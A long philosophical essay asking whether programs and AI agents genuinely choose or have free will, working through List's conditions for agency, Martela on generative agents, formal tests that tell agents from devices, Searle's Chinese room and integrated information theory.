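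Whether the agent is predictable depends on where the function is. If an engineer stored the number and the starting point in a robot, anyone who read its memory could predict its choices. Hossenfelder instead treats the function as something like a fundamental law of nature, which doesn't follow from anything else. She says the example isn't meant to describe the real world, but it does show that a choice can be determined without being predictable from the past. However, the digits have nothing to do with the options. If option 5 were to walk off a cliff, the agent would still take it when the next digit was 5. If choosing involves comparing options, this agent is no more making a choice than one that rolls a die.

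In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also requires more than randomness. He requires Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty that we can't express as probabilities. A radioactive atom fails this condition because physicists know how likely it is to decay in the next minute. An ordinary digital program fails because anyone with access to it can copy it perfectly, put the copy in the same state, give it the same inputs and see what it does. On this view, such a program lacks the kind of freedom that matters, however sophisticated it is.

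Copying a program makes it easy to predict without any insight into how it works, and avoids the diagonal argument as long as nobody shows the original what the copy did. It is less clear why this should affect whether the original chooses. Suppose an engineer copies the searching program at noon and runs the copy a minute before the original. The original still lists its moves, scores them and compares the scores, just as it would have without the copy. If being copied deprived it of a choice, whether it chose would depend on what somebody did elsewhere. The mere possibility of copying doesn't seem to matter either, since the program does the same work on a machine that nobody can copy. Copying is a good test of whether a program is free from prediction, but using it as a test of choice requires a separate argument that choosing requires that freedom.

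### Taking up a challenge

The physicist Mark Hadley thinks unpredictability has little to do with free will. His paper *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* describes an imaginary fairground figure that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, and then either drinks it or doesn't. Two wheels hidden in a box are enough to make its behaviour very hard for an onlooker to predict. Ten wheels with ten settings each give the box ten billion possible states, but the figure is still clockwork. A Geiger counter is even less predictable, and nobody thinks it has free will.

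Hadley proposes a different test, which he would apply to an alien that might be a living creature or a robot. We challenge it to do something it would normally have no reason to do, such as going close to a fire. If it sometimes changes its behaviour in response, we conclude that it could do otherwise.

He then describes a deterministic agent that would pass. It weighs several goals, including independence, which it satisfies by responding to challenges. Suppose it gives a value of 8 to signing its name with its right hand and 2 to using its left, so it normally uses its right. If someone asks whether it has to, the independence goal raises the left hand's value by 7, to 9, and the agent switches. The agent can also challenge itself and record the results. After a while, it can truthfully report that it usually uses its right hand but has used its left when challenged.

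Unlike the program that always does the opposite, Hadley's agent weighs the challenge against its other goals, and it would probably refuse to jump into the fire. It is also completely predictable to anyone who knows its values and hears the challenge. So if Hadley is right that such an agent has free will, free will doesn't require unpredictability.

His aim is to explain the common belief that we could have done otherwise, and the agent's record would be a natural source for that belief. But his challenge is less convincing as a test of choosing. A device that switches hands whenever it hears the word "otherwise" would pass that part of the test without weighing anything. Luther would have failed it when he was challenged to recant and refused, even though people remember him for that decision.

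### The hash function and the diner

We can test whether unpredictability is sufficient for choice with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Programmers use hash functions to check whether a file has changed. With a good one, changing a single letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to find the string for a new file except by calculating it. (Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.)

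Suppose a program calculates the hash of the current position in our game, and plays A if the last binary digit is 0 and B if it is 1. Its opponent can't predict its moves from experience, and even its programmer has to run the calculation to find out what it will do. But the program doesn't evaluate where A or B leads, so it may make a losing move when a winning one is available. If unpredictability were enough for genuine choice, a predictable program could gain it by switching to this rule, even if it then played worse.

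We can test whether a genuine choice must be unpredictable with an example from List. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so he always orders a non-alcoholic one at restaurants, and friends who know this can predict his order. He says he still faces a choice and that what he drinks is up to him. A stranger at the next table can't predict the order, but it would be odd to say that whether List makes a choice depends on who is watching.

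Even if his friends' predictions were perfect rather than just very reliable, they wouldn't force the drink on him, and he would order it for the same reason as before. If the worry is that his physical state had already fixed what he would order, this is the argument from determinism again, and it would apply just as well if nobody ever made a prediction.

The friends also only need to know what he likes and what is on the menu; they don't have to simulate his brain. Nobody can predict the hash program this way, because it has no goals.

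## When a system is best explained as a choosing agent

List's friends predict his order from what he likes and what he can see on the menu. Dennett calls this way of explaining a system the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to act rationally on them. Someone who has never seen the code of our searching program can predict its move the same way, by reasoning that it wants to win and can tell that A is better than B, so it will play A.

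Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. For the program, that would mean following the currents through the chip. The design stance lies between the two. In it, we assume that a thing will do what its designer built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set.

For Dennett, anything that we can "usefully and voluminously" predict from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. Many people feel that this makes agency depend on the observer. List keeps the method but treats its success as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Physicists explain a great deal by assuming that gravity exists, which is evidence that it does. Similarly, if we explain a system well by treating it as an agent, we have evidence that it is one. List also compares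 this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that its owner can drive but isn't what that ability consists in. People without licences can sometimes drive, so on List's view there could also be agents that nobody needs to explain as agents.

### Three conditions and three steps

According to List, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

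- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of its actions.

He takes these conditions from the way courts and ordinary people judge one another. Someone who plans a crime meets all three, but someone who hurts another person while sleepwalking doesn't. His definitions of belief and desire are deliberately undemanding. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to be achieved or ranks several such states. Neither definition mentions consciousness, so neither excludes a computer.

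List thinks that once we explain something as an intentional agent, we have already assumed that it has alternatives. He finds the same three steps in intentional explanations across the social sciences:

1. The agent has a choice between several options.
2. It considers or evaluates them in the light of its goals.
3. It chooses one of them on that basis.

A political scientist who explains a vote by the voter's preferences assumes that the voter could have chosen any of several parties, because otherwise the voter would have had nothing to compare. These alternatives are possible in List's agential sense, which is compatible with determinism at the physical level.

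However, an explanation can rely on a false assumption, and we could apply the same three steps to the thrown stone and its imaginary options. List adds that intentional explanations suit the questions people ask, which are often about why one thing happened instead of another, such as why a self-driving car carried on at a junction when it should have stopped. But we can also ask why a stone rolled left instead of right, and we can answer that from the slope of the ground without supposing that the stone had any options. The alternatives are therefore only as credible as the intentional explanation that relies on them.

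### The state that makes the difference

List explains causal control with two counterfactuals, statements about what would happen in other circumstances. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if both are true:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

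In List's example, he raises his arm in a committee meeting because he intends to vote yes. Without that intention he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would have raised his arm even if the meeting had been slightly different. His exact brain state doesn't make the same difference, because he would probably still have raised his arm if a few neurons had fired a moment later.

The searching program passes the test. It would have played B if its scoring formula had favoured B, and it would still have played A if the same formula had run on a different chip. The table program's move also has a difference-making cause, the entry "A" in its list. But that entry isn't a goal or a belief about where A leads, so the program lacks causal control in List's sense.

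*Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, by Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, shows that the two counterfactuals need an addition. The paper describes a simulated robot infected by a virus that waits until the robot has found an injured comrade and formed the intention to help him, then makes the robot attack the comrade. Without that intention, the robot wouldn't have attacked, and as long as the virus is there, the same intention will lead to an attack in similar circumstances. The intention to help therefore counts as the difference-making cause of the attack, although the robot has lost control. List says that mental states must make the "right" causal difference, so he could require the intention to match the action. Bello and colleagues instead gave the robot a way to monitor and control its own actions, which defeated the hijacking in their simulation.

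### The chess computer

McCarthy credits a chess program with a little free will because it considers alternatives. List concludes that we should not attribute free will to such a machine, because he thinks we can explain it equally well without mentioning options, goals or choices. We can describe it as a deterministic system whose states are the positions on the board, with a rule that takes each position to the next. He says the same of a thermostat, which we can describe as a simple mechanical device, so calling either one a choosing agent would over-interpret it.

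It isn't clear that this description replaces the one in terms of options and scores. A rule from each state to the next exists for every deterministic system, including a person if physics is deterministic, so the existence of such a rule can't by itself show that the machine doesn't choose. Perhaps we must also be able to state the rule. We could do that by listing the machine's move in every position, but chess has far too many positions. We could instead give a procedure for finding the move, but the obvious one is to list the legal moves, score them and take the highest, which is the description we were trying to avoid. List acknowledges in a footnote that if the rule has to refer to the function that scores the moves, one might say that we haven't really eliminated choice from the explanation.

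List could reply that scoring moves is only a procedure, which we can describe without adding that the machine wants to win. But we could say this of any system whose code we understand, even a sophisticated one. Whether List attributes free will to a system seems to depend on how well we understand it. He says that if an AI system is so complex that explaining it in any other way is practically infeasible, we could be justified in attributing free will to it, as we are with people. Suppose we run the same search routine on tic-tac-toe and then on a game so large that nobody can follow the calculation. The routine would seem to gain free will in the larger game, although it generates, scores and compares moves exactly as before.

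Whether other explanations are feasible also depends on who is explaining. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who can calculate a chess program's move from its electronics. If they could do the same with a human brain, they would have no practical need to treat people as agents. As a realist, List can reasonably answer that people would still be agents, because the Martians' abilities affect only what the Martians need to assume. But the same answer weakens his verdict that the chess computer isn't an agent. If we don't need to treat it as an agent, we lack one kind of evidence that it is one. To conclude that it isn't, we need to know something about the machine itself, and McCarthy's point that it compares its options is some evidence that it is an agent.

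List's standard has also varied. In the 2024 draft, List asks whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as a choosing agent. In the later version, List asks for "good explanatory reasons", but for the chess computer requires the agential explanation to be "clearly superior". If good reasons were enough, there would be a reasonable case for counting the chess computer as a choosing agent, since its opponents constantly explain its moves by what it is threatening or defending.

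*Choiciness*, an unsigned set of notes, considers the view that choice exists only in the observer's model. In one example, Bob knows that Alice will accept an ice cream but can't predict whether she will take vanilla or chocolate, so he thinks of her as having a choice. If she takes vanilla every time, he adds this to his model of her as a preference. The notes also mention a difficulty for this view. Bob can't predict when Alice will have an epileptic seizure either, and the seizure comes from inside her, but he doesn't regard it as her choice. So being unable to predict what Alice does is not enough for Bob to see it as a choice, and presumably he must also be able to explain it by something she wants.

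Other recent work again considers a system's internal workings. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we should use both an AI system's architecture and its behaviour to judge whether it is an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions. This criterion is close to McCarthy's, and it would distinguish our searching program from the table on a board of any size.

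### Voyager and the Spitenik

*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies List's three conditions to "generative agents", which combine a large language model with memory, planning and some means of acting. Such an agent sets itself goals, breaks them down into plans, and adjusts the plans according to what happens. Martela's two examples are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and the Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft.

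Like List, Martela argues from explanation. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that both agents seem to meet all three conditions, and that we have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them. He told ZME Science that if something meets the conditions, "we can't but conclude that it has free will".

Suppose an agent built on a language model sets out to make a stone pickaxe, discovers that it has no wood for the handle, and walks to a forest. Saying that it wants a pickaxe and needs wood explains the detour, and lets us predict that it wouldn't have gone if we had given it some wood. Nobody could get the same prediction by reading the billions of numbers in the language model. The design stance would help a little, because we could say that one part of the program gets a task from the model and another part carries it out,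 but we couldn't predict the trip to the forest from that. By List's standard, the case for genuine choice is stronger for this agent than for the chess computer.

An engineer could also test the agent for causal control. If it stores its current goal as text, she could replace "make a pickaxe" with "build a house" and see whether its actions change accordingly. If they didn't, the stored goal would not be controlling its actions, and the agent would fail List's third condition. The Spitenik can't supply this kind of evidence because it is a fictional drone and its behavior is invented. It can only illustrate what the conditions would imply for a machine that met them.

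Even the first condition is controversial for language models. Critics call them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce text that statistically fits their input without believing any of it. List replies, drawing on Levinstein and Herrmann, that accurate beliefs about the world could help a model predict text, so training might produce them as a by-product. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual components inside language models that encode where places are and when things happened. These findings support the view that the models represent the world, which is what List requires of a belief. Evidence for desires has to come from elsewhere, such as the engineer's experiment, because these findings don't show that the models have goals.

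Martela calls what these agents have "functional free will". ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold* reports that he distinguishes it from "physical free will", which would require an entity to escape physical determinism. List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but wouldn't use these labels, because they might suggest that functional free will is an inferior version of the physical kind. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agency, so there is no physical kind for the machines to lack. An incompatibilist may prefer Martela's labels because they suggest that functional free will is inferior.

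List is also more cautious than Martela about existing machines. He offers a framework without claiming that any current system has free will, whereas Aalto University says Martela's case studies apply broadly to the generative agents now available. Martela thinks free will brings AI a step closer to moral responsibility but accepts that it isn't sufficient.

### Asking for more than a good explanation

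In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that the intentional stance can establish agency. The stance helps us predict a system's behaviour, he argues, but it doesn't show whether the system's states mean anything to the system itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but hasn't made a mistake, whereas someone who thinks she sees a dog when there isn't one is mistaken. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models likewise get their meaning from us.

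This is a good objection to Dennett's definition. It works less well against List, who says only that a successful explanation is evidence of agency. To answer List, Keshet has to discount that evidence, and he does so by pointing to how language models produce text. At each step, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a random draw usually picks one. If "train" has a probability of 0.6 and "bus" 0.4, the draw will pick "bus" in about four runs out of ten, even though the computation before the draw is the same in every run. Keshet is right that this draw isn't a choice. But it is only the last step, and engineers can remove it by always taking the most probable token. The harder question is how the model arrived at those probabilities.

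Keshet answers that the model follows statistical patterns and doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. He says the same about "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps and may compare several candidate answers. His reason is that they select an answer by its likelihood, its consistency or a score that somebody else defined. List would reply that these are descriptions of the mechanism, and that a person can recognise reasons even though their neurons don't. If so, the mechanism doesn't rule out that the model recognises reasons, but this doesn't show that it does. Keshet's main conclusion is about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent to treat its actions as its own commitments. A system could make choices without meeting that requirement.

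*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, accepts List's conditions as necessary but argues that they aren't sufficient. It distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed goals flexibly, without a person intervening at each step |
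| Strong free will | Functional autonomy, plus the ability to revise one's ultimate goals on the basis of values |
| Moral responsibility | Strong free will, plus sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons |

The paper places all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy. It holds that strong free will requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride, because nothing can matter to a system without feelings. It also draws on the philosopher Robert Kane's view that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own goals, which a system isn't if a developer wrote them. The paper cites experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. Those experiments are evidence about how people use the term "free will", but people could be wrong about what robots can do.

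The paper also warns that if we call AI systems free, developers will say "the system decided, not us" and escape blame. Companies may well try this, but List separates free will from responsibility, so nothing in his account would excuse them. The risk that companies will use this excuse also isn't evidence about whether the system decided anything.

Some of the criticism misses its target. The paper says that List treats high-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal power, although causal control is one of his three conditions and he explains it by mental states that make a difference to actions. (The paper's references include two works on AI under List's name, but not *Can AI systems have free will?*.)

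The paper's position on choice is more permissive than its position on free will. It describes functional autonomy as the ability "to choose and adapt" without human intervention, which seems to imply that machines at this level choose. A stricter requirement for choice alone would be hard to justify, since someone who picks soup over salad chooses without revising her ultimate goals.

### Agent or device

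If explanation is evidence of agency, we might try to measure how strong the evidence is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" description says directly which output follows each input, while an "agent" description gives a goal and says that the system does what best achieves it. If we start by considering the two equally likely, then after observing some behaviour

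probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of that behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Each possible agent seeks one of the balloons. Each possible device is a table that gives a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. With 24 combinations and four moves, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such tables.

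In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose the triangle takes a winding path to the red balloon, and each step is the only move a perfect seeker of that balloon would make. A seeker of any other balloon would have moved differently, so if all four goals are equally likely, G is ¼. Suppose the path includes five of the 24 combinations. If all tables are equally likely, only one in 4⁵ gives the move the triangle made for all five, so D is about 0.001. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 0.25 / 0.251, or about 99.6%. If the path had been a straight line that included only one combination, D would also have been ¼, and the probability would have been 50%.

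The full method allows for occasional mistakes, and Orseau and colleagues report that it can still classify a system as an agent even if the system occasionally switches goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tried the method only in small grid worlds.

For the thermostat, the device description is "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the agent description is "keep the temperature close to the setting". Both are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge". In one version of their method, each extra binary digit in a description halves the description's initial weight. The probability that the thermostat is an agent would be 50% if the two descriptions had the same length, and 80% if the agent description were two digits shorter. List refuses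 to call the thermostat an agent when the two explanations are equally good, whereas this method leaves the question open.

The method gives less support to List's view of game-playing machines. Orseau and colleagues discuss the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without search. Describing it as a device would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing it as an agent takes only a short phrase, "it wants to win at Go". They conclude that the intentional stance can suit a system very well even if the system only reacts to its input.

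The agent description is short partly because it leaves out how to win. The observer has to work out the best moves, and the method doesn't count this work toward the description's length. If a device description can be any program, it can include a general procedure for finding the best action, and it will then be at most a fixed amount longer than the agent description. The result therefore depends on which descriptions the observer allows and how she weights them. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

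The calculation uses only behaviour, so it gives the same answer for all three of our game programs. At most, it shows that it is useful to treat the table as if it wanted to win. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defends the study of such "as-if" agency and argues that we shouldn't ignore thermostats even if they lack something that true agents have. It also reports that the conditions for interpreting a system as updating beliefs by Bayes' rule are relatively weak. If so, passing such a test is weak evidence for anyone who, like List, is looking for real agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

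### If the heater cooled the room

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. The method might classify a rock as an agent because it happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Compression is also little use when a system makes only one simple decision, because its behaviour can't be described any more briefly. They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

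Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. It therefore tries to go right. If we now move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this from repeated trials, it will try to go left. It should also try to go left if we leave the cheese alone but make the ice so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. In both cases, the mouse changes its behaviour because the results of its actions have changed.

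Kenton and colleagues apply the test to the thermostat by replacing the heater with a machine that cools the room. When the temperature falls below the setting, the thermostat turns the machine on as usual, and the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent by this definition. Similarly, they regard the process of training a neural network with rewards as an agent, but generally not the finished network, because its behaviour is then fixed.

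We can try the same change on the earlier thermostat that compares two predictions. Suppose we update its predictions for the room's temperature in ten minutes to 17.5 degrees with the machine on and 18.5 with it off. It leaves the machine off, because 18.5 is closer to its target of 20. The ordinary thermostat can't use this information because it has no predictions to update. By this test, the predicting thermostat is an agent as long as something keeps its predictions up to date.

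Unlike Orseau's method, the test also distinguishes between our game programs, as a new scoring formula did. If we change the rules so that A loses immediately, the searching program plays B once it has the new rules, while the other two keep playing A until someone works out a new table or retrains the network.

However, we had to give the searching program the new rules, and it isn't obvious why that counts as informing it while writing a new table counts as rebuilding the other program. An engineer does both by changing a computer's memory. The best reason to treat them differently is that when she changes one rule, the searching program works out its new moves in every position itself, whereas someone else has to work out the new entries for the table.

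A similar problem affects the formal version of the test. Kenton and colleagues use a causal diagram that separates ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, which determine how the ordinary ones behave. The slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's rule for choosing a direction are both mechanism variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a mechanism. We can draw essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, and their algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two diagrams.

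## Whether a running program chooses or only simulates choosing

If a robot behaved exactly like a person, we would find it irresistible to explain its actions by its beliefs and goals. The philosopher John Searle accepted this, but he thought we should give up the explanation as soon as we learned that the robot was only following a formal program. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no program is enough by itself to give a machine understanding, or any other mental state that is about something. He was not writing about choice, but we can extend his argument to it:

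1. A running program manipulates symbols by rules that depend on the symbols' form, not on what they stand for.
2. Manipulating symbols that stand for options is not the same as preferring one of the options or judging it to be better.
3. A system makes a choice only if it prefers or judges.
4. Therefore, a machine doesn't make a choice just by running a program, even if the program is a perfect model of how somebody chooses.

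Searle's conclusion is only about what a program can do by itself. He accepted that machines can think, because he regarded people as a special kind of machine.

In his best-known example, a man who can't read Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. To adapt this to our board game, suppose a clerk in a closed room carries out the searching program by hand. Slips of paper with marks on them arrive under the door. He looks the marks up in a rule book, writes down others, and eventually compares a row of seven strokes with a row of three. He pushes out the slip that goes with the longer row, and someone outside plays A. The clerk doesn't know that the marks describe a game, and he has no opinion about A or B.

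One reply is that the clerk is only part of the system, and that the choice belongs to the clerk, the rule book and the slips together. Searle answered by having the man in the Chinese room memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. The clerk could do the same and still not prefer A, but the reply doesn't depend on the clerk preferring A. To show that nothing in the room prefers A, Searle must also assume that any preference produced by the work in the clerk's head would be the clerk's own, which a defender of the program can deny.

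### Storms and sums

Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. By the same reasoning, a program that simulates choosing might not actually choose.

The main reply is that some simulations are examples of what they simulate. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5, it gets 12 and has really added them. If it simulates an old computer running a chess program, its opponent can really lose. A simulated storm isn't a storm, because storms consist of moving air and water, which the computer doesn't contain. But anything that gets from some numbers to their sum has added them. So we need to know whether choosing is more like a storm or more like adding. Drescher compared it to adding up a list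 of numbers.

Searle conceded that a device can calculate without understanding what it calculates. He wrote that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", which means that nothing in it is about anything. The machine prints "4" without knowing that this means four. His argument allows for machines that choose if choosing is a kind of calculating, but not if choosing requires some understanding of the options.

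A program's real effects don't settle whether it chooses or only simulates choosing. A route planner's choices may seem different from a simulated storm because they can send a real car down the ring road, while the simulated rain stays in the computer. But if we connected the storm simulation to a garden sprinkler, the lawn would get wet without there being a storm.

In the comments on the LessWrong post that counts anything that turns information into action as a chooser, a critic compared decisions in a deterministic universe to events in a simulated one, which can seem real without being so. The post's author asked whether a program is any less real when run by an interpreter, which carries out the program's instructions, in effect by simulating a computer. The critic thought it could be less real, because an interpreter can include a sandbox, which prevents the program from affecting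 anything outside. The author answered that a faithful sandbox makes no difference from the program's side, but granted that an outside observer could tell the two situations apart.

The sandbox example helps separate a choice from its effects. If our searching program runs in a sandbox, it still compares A with B and selects A, but no piece moves on the real board. Similarly, a voter whose ballot goes missing has still chosen a candidate. So the sandbox is no new reason to deny that the program chooses. If the interpreter has no sandbox, the program behaves as it would without the interpreter, though probably more slowly.

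A defender of the program has to show that a process counts as choosing because of how it is organised. For McCarthy, the comparison of consequences is what matters. Good moves aren't enough to show that the program chooses, since the lookup table makes them too. Searle cites a demonstration by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones can serve as a computer. If organisation is all that matters, the defender also has to accept that somebody who used these to run the searching program would have built a chooser out of stones and paper.

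The critic has to say what this organisation leaves out, and show that people have it. It isn't enough that the parts manipulating the symbols don't understand them, because neurons don't understand their signals either. Searle answered that brains have causal powers that a program doesn't provide. He thought it was an empirical question whether other materials could have these powers, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than chlorophyll's. He didn't say what the powers are, but other critics have proposed candidates, including a living thing's need to maintain itself.

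### The gap between reasons and action

Searle described what choosing is like most fully in *Rationality in Action* (2001). He thought that when we act rationally, there is a gap between our reasons and what we do. In *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will* (2010), he gives the example of deciding which presidential candidate to vote for. He had reasons, but he didn't experience them as forcing the decision. There is a second gap between deciding and acting, since we still have to do what we decided. The third comes up in long projects such as learning French, which we have to keep going after we start. We experience no such gap when we look at an object in broad daylight, because what we see is not up to us.

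The searching program seems to have no gap between scoring a move highest and playing it. Once it scores A at 7 and the other move at 3, it plays A. Laziness can't stop it, as it might stop a person. Searle thought only a being that could act irrationally can act rationally, and by that standard the program's move isn't rational.

However, Searle was not sure that people have a gap either. In his review *Can rationality be kicked into a gap?*, Anthony Freeman explains that Searle places it between the total state of the brain at one time and its state at a later time. If the gap is real, the earlier state is not sufficient to produce the later one. Searle admitted that this didn't solve the problem of free will. In the 2010 lecture, he said that, from what we know about the world, it seems overwhelmingly likely that determinism is true and free will is false. If so, the gap we experience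 doesn't exist, and by his standard people don't choose freely any more than programs do.

The gap therefore combines two requirements. The first is that earlier causes don't fix the decision, as in the argument from determinism. Connecting the program to a radioactive source would meet this requirement, but would only make the program random. The second is consciousness. Searle argued that only a conscious agent could have free will, because having a sense of alternative possibilities requires consciousness. This second requirement would separate people from programs even if both were deterministic.

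Searle also thought that we can't avoid treating ourselves as free. A diner choosing between pork and veal can't avoid the choice by telling the waiter that he is a determinist and will wait to see what he orders, because waiting is also something he decides to do. A planning program can't skip its search just because it is deterministic either. Searle would reply that the program has no view of itself at all, so it doesn't take itself to be free. He granted that having to treat ourselves as free doesn't prove that we are.

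### Deciding by calculation, choosing by judgement

In the 1960s, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed by how readily they confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding from choosing. He considered deciding a kind of calculation that a machine can be programmed to do. He reserved choosing for people because, he argued, it depends on judgement, which draws on a person's values and experience.

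Suppose a court sets prison sentences by points, with three points for an offence, two for a previous conviction, and a year in prison for each point. In Weizenbaum's sense, a program that adds the points and returns five years has decided the sentence, while a judge who considers the defendant's life and gives him two years instead has chosen it. By this standard, the searching program decides on A but does not choose it.

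The distinction between judgement and calculation seems to assume, without proof, that judgement isn't a complicated kind of calculation. McCarthy once asked Weizenbaum what judges know that we can't tell a computer. If a judge can explain why a defendant should get two years, a programmer could add her reason to the program. If she can't, it is hard to tell whether her decision came from judgement or from her mood. Weizenbaum might answer that no list of reasons would be complete, because a good judge can recognise that something matters even if nobody had thought of it before. This argument was stronger when programmers had to write out every rule. Language models learn from examples and can respond to considerations that nobody listed for them. That doesn't show that they have judgement, but we can't deny that they have it just because nobody could write down the rules.

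Weizenbaum found McCarthy's question obscene. He thought we shouldn't give computers certain tasks even if they could do them, because any intelligence a computer had would be alien to human concerns. He may have been right that a defendant should have a human judge, but this is a claim about what we should let machines do, and it would also apply to a machine that really chose.

### Four gates and a hundred and seventeen

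Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, use integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, to argue that people have free will in a full sense and that digital computers have none, however intelligently they behave.

The theory starts from features that every experience has and looks for a physical counterpart of each. For example, when I look at my bedroom, I see its left and right sides as one whole. A physical system that has experiences should therefore be a whole too. To test for this, we imagine cutting the connections between the system's parts and calculate how much less we could then infer about its past and future from its present state. We repeat this for every way of dividing the system, and the smallest reduction is its integrated information, φ (phi).

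For example, suppose two switches swap states at each tick of a clock. If we cut the connections between them, we can't predict anything about the pair's next state from either switch's current state, so the pair does something that its parts don't do separately. If each switch instead keeps its own state, there are no connections to cut, and φ is zero. According to the theory, a system exists "for itself", and is conscious, if its φ is higher than that of any other system that shares parts with it. Everything else, including rocks and human bodies, exists only for an observer.

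In outline, the argument against computers is:

1. Only something that exists for itself can genuinely cause anything.
2. In a free choice, a conscious reason for one of several alternatives causes a decision, and the decision causes an action.
3. A digital computer doesn't exist for itself as a whole, whatever program it runs.
4. Therefore, the computer doesn't genuinely cause anything, and so it doesn't choose.

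To support the third premise, Tononi and colleagues compare a system of four logic gates (simple circuits that switch on or off depending on their inputs) with a 117-gate computer that simulates it. The four gates form a single whole with a φ above zero. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero, although some of its parts, such as its clock and its memory registers, form small wholes of their own. Those small wholes would be the same if the computer were simulating something else, and no part of the computer has the organisation of the four gates.

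The argument is about hardware because φ depends on how the physical parts affect one another. If a programmer replaces the searching program with a perfect simulation of a human brain, the computer as a whole will still have a φ of zero. An engineer might change φ by building the circuits differently. Tononi and colleagues leave aside fully neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons. In principle, then, the same program could run on two machines and list the same moves with the same scores, but be part of a choice on only one of them.

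Even with the right hardware, a system would exercise free will only if it also consciously imagined alternatives, weighed reasons, decided, and controlled its action. A driver absorbed in music on an empty highway is conscious and in control of the car, but she begins to exercise free will only when she wonders whether to turn left for home or right for a snack.

Tononi and colleagues, unlike Searle, think a free choice can be completely predictable. They distinguish predicting an event from causing it. If one push starts two identical rows of dominoes, the fall of a domino in the first row predicts the fall of the next domino in both rows, but causes only the fall in its own row. A simulation of someone's brain could likewise predict her decision without making it. Krumm and Müller would say that John the cook is the source of his omelette both in the safe and in the kitchen, whereas on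 integrated information theory he makes the decision only in the kitchen.

The first premise is hard to accept. Tononi and colleagues say that a rock that rolls down a hill into an empty car is a cause only relative to an observer, because neither the rock nor the car exists for itself. They admit this may seem counterintuitive. They don't ask us to stop saying that the rock caused the crash, so we can presumably still say that the program caused the move. To conclude that the program doesn't choose, we have to agree that choosing requires the stronger sort of causation.

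Critics' main objection to the theory itself is that no experiment on behaviour could confirm its claims about cases like the 117 gates. Adrien Doerig and colleagues developed this objection in *The unfolding argument* (2019). We learn what people experience from what they say and do. But for a network with feedback, which can have a high φ, we can in principle build one without feedback that gives the same responses and has a φ of zero. Both would describe the same experiences, so we can't use their descriptions to test whether experience depends on φ.

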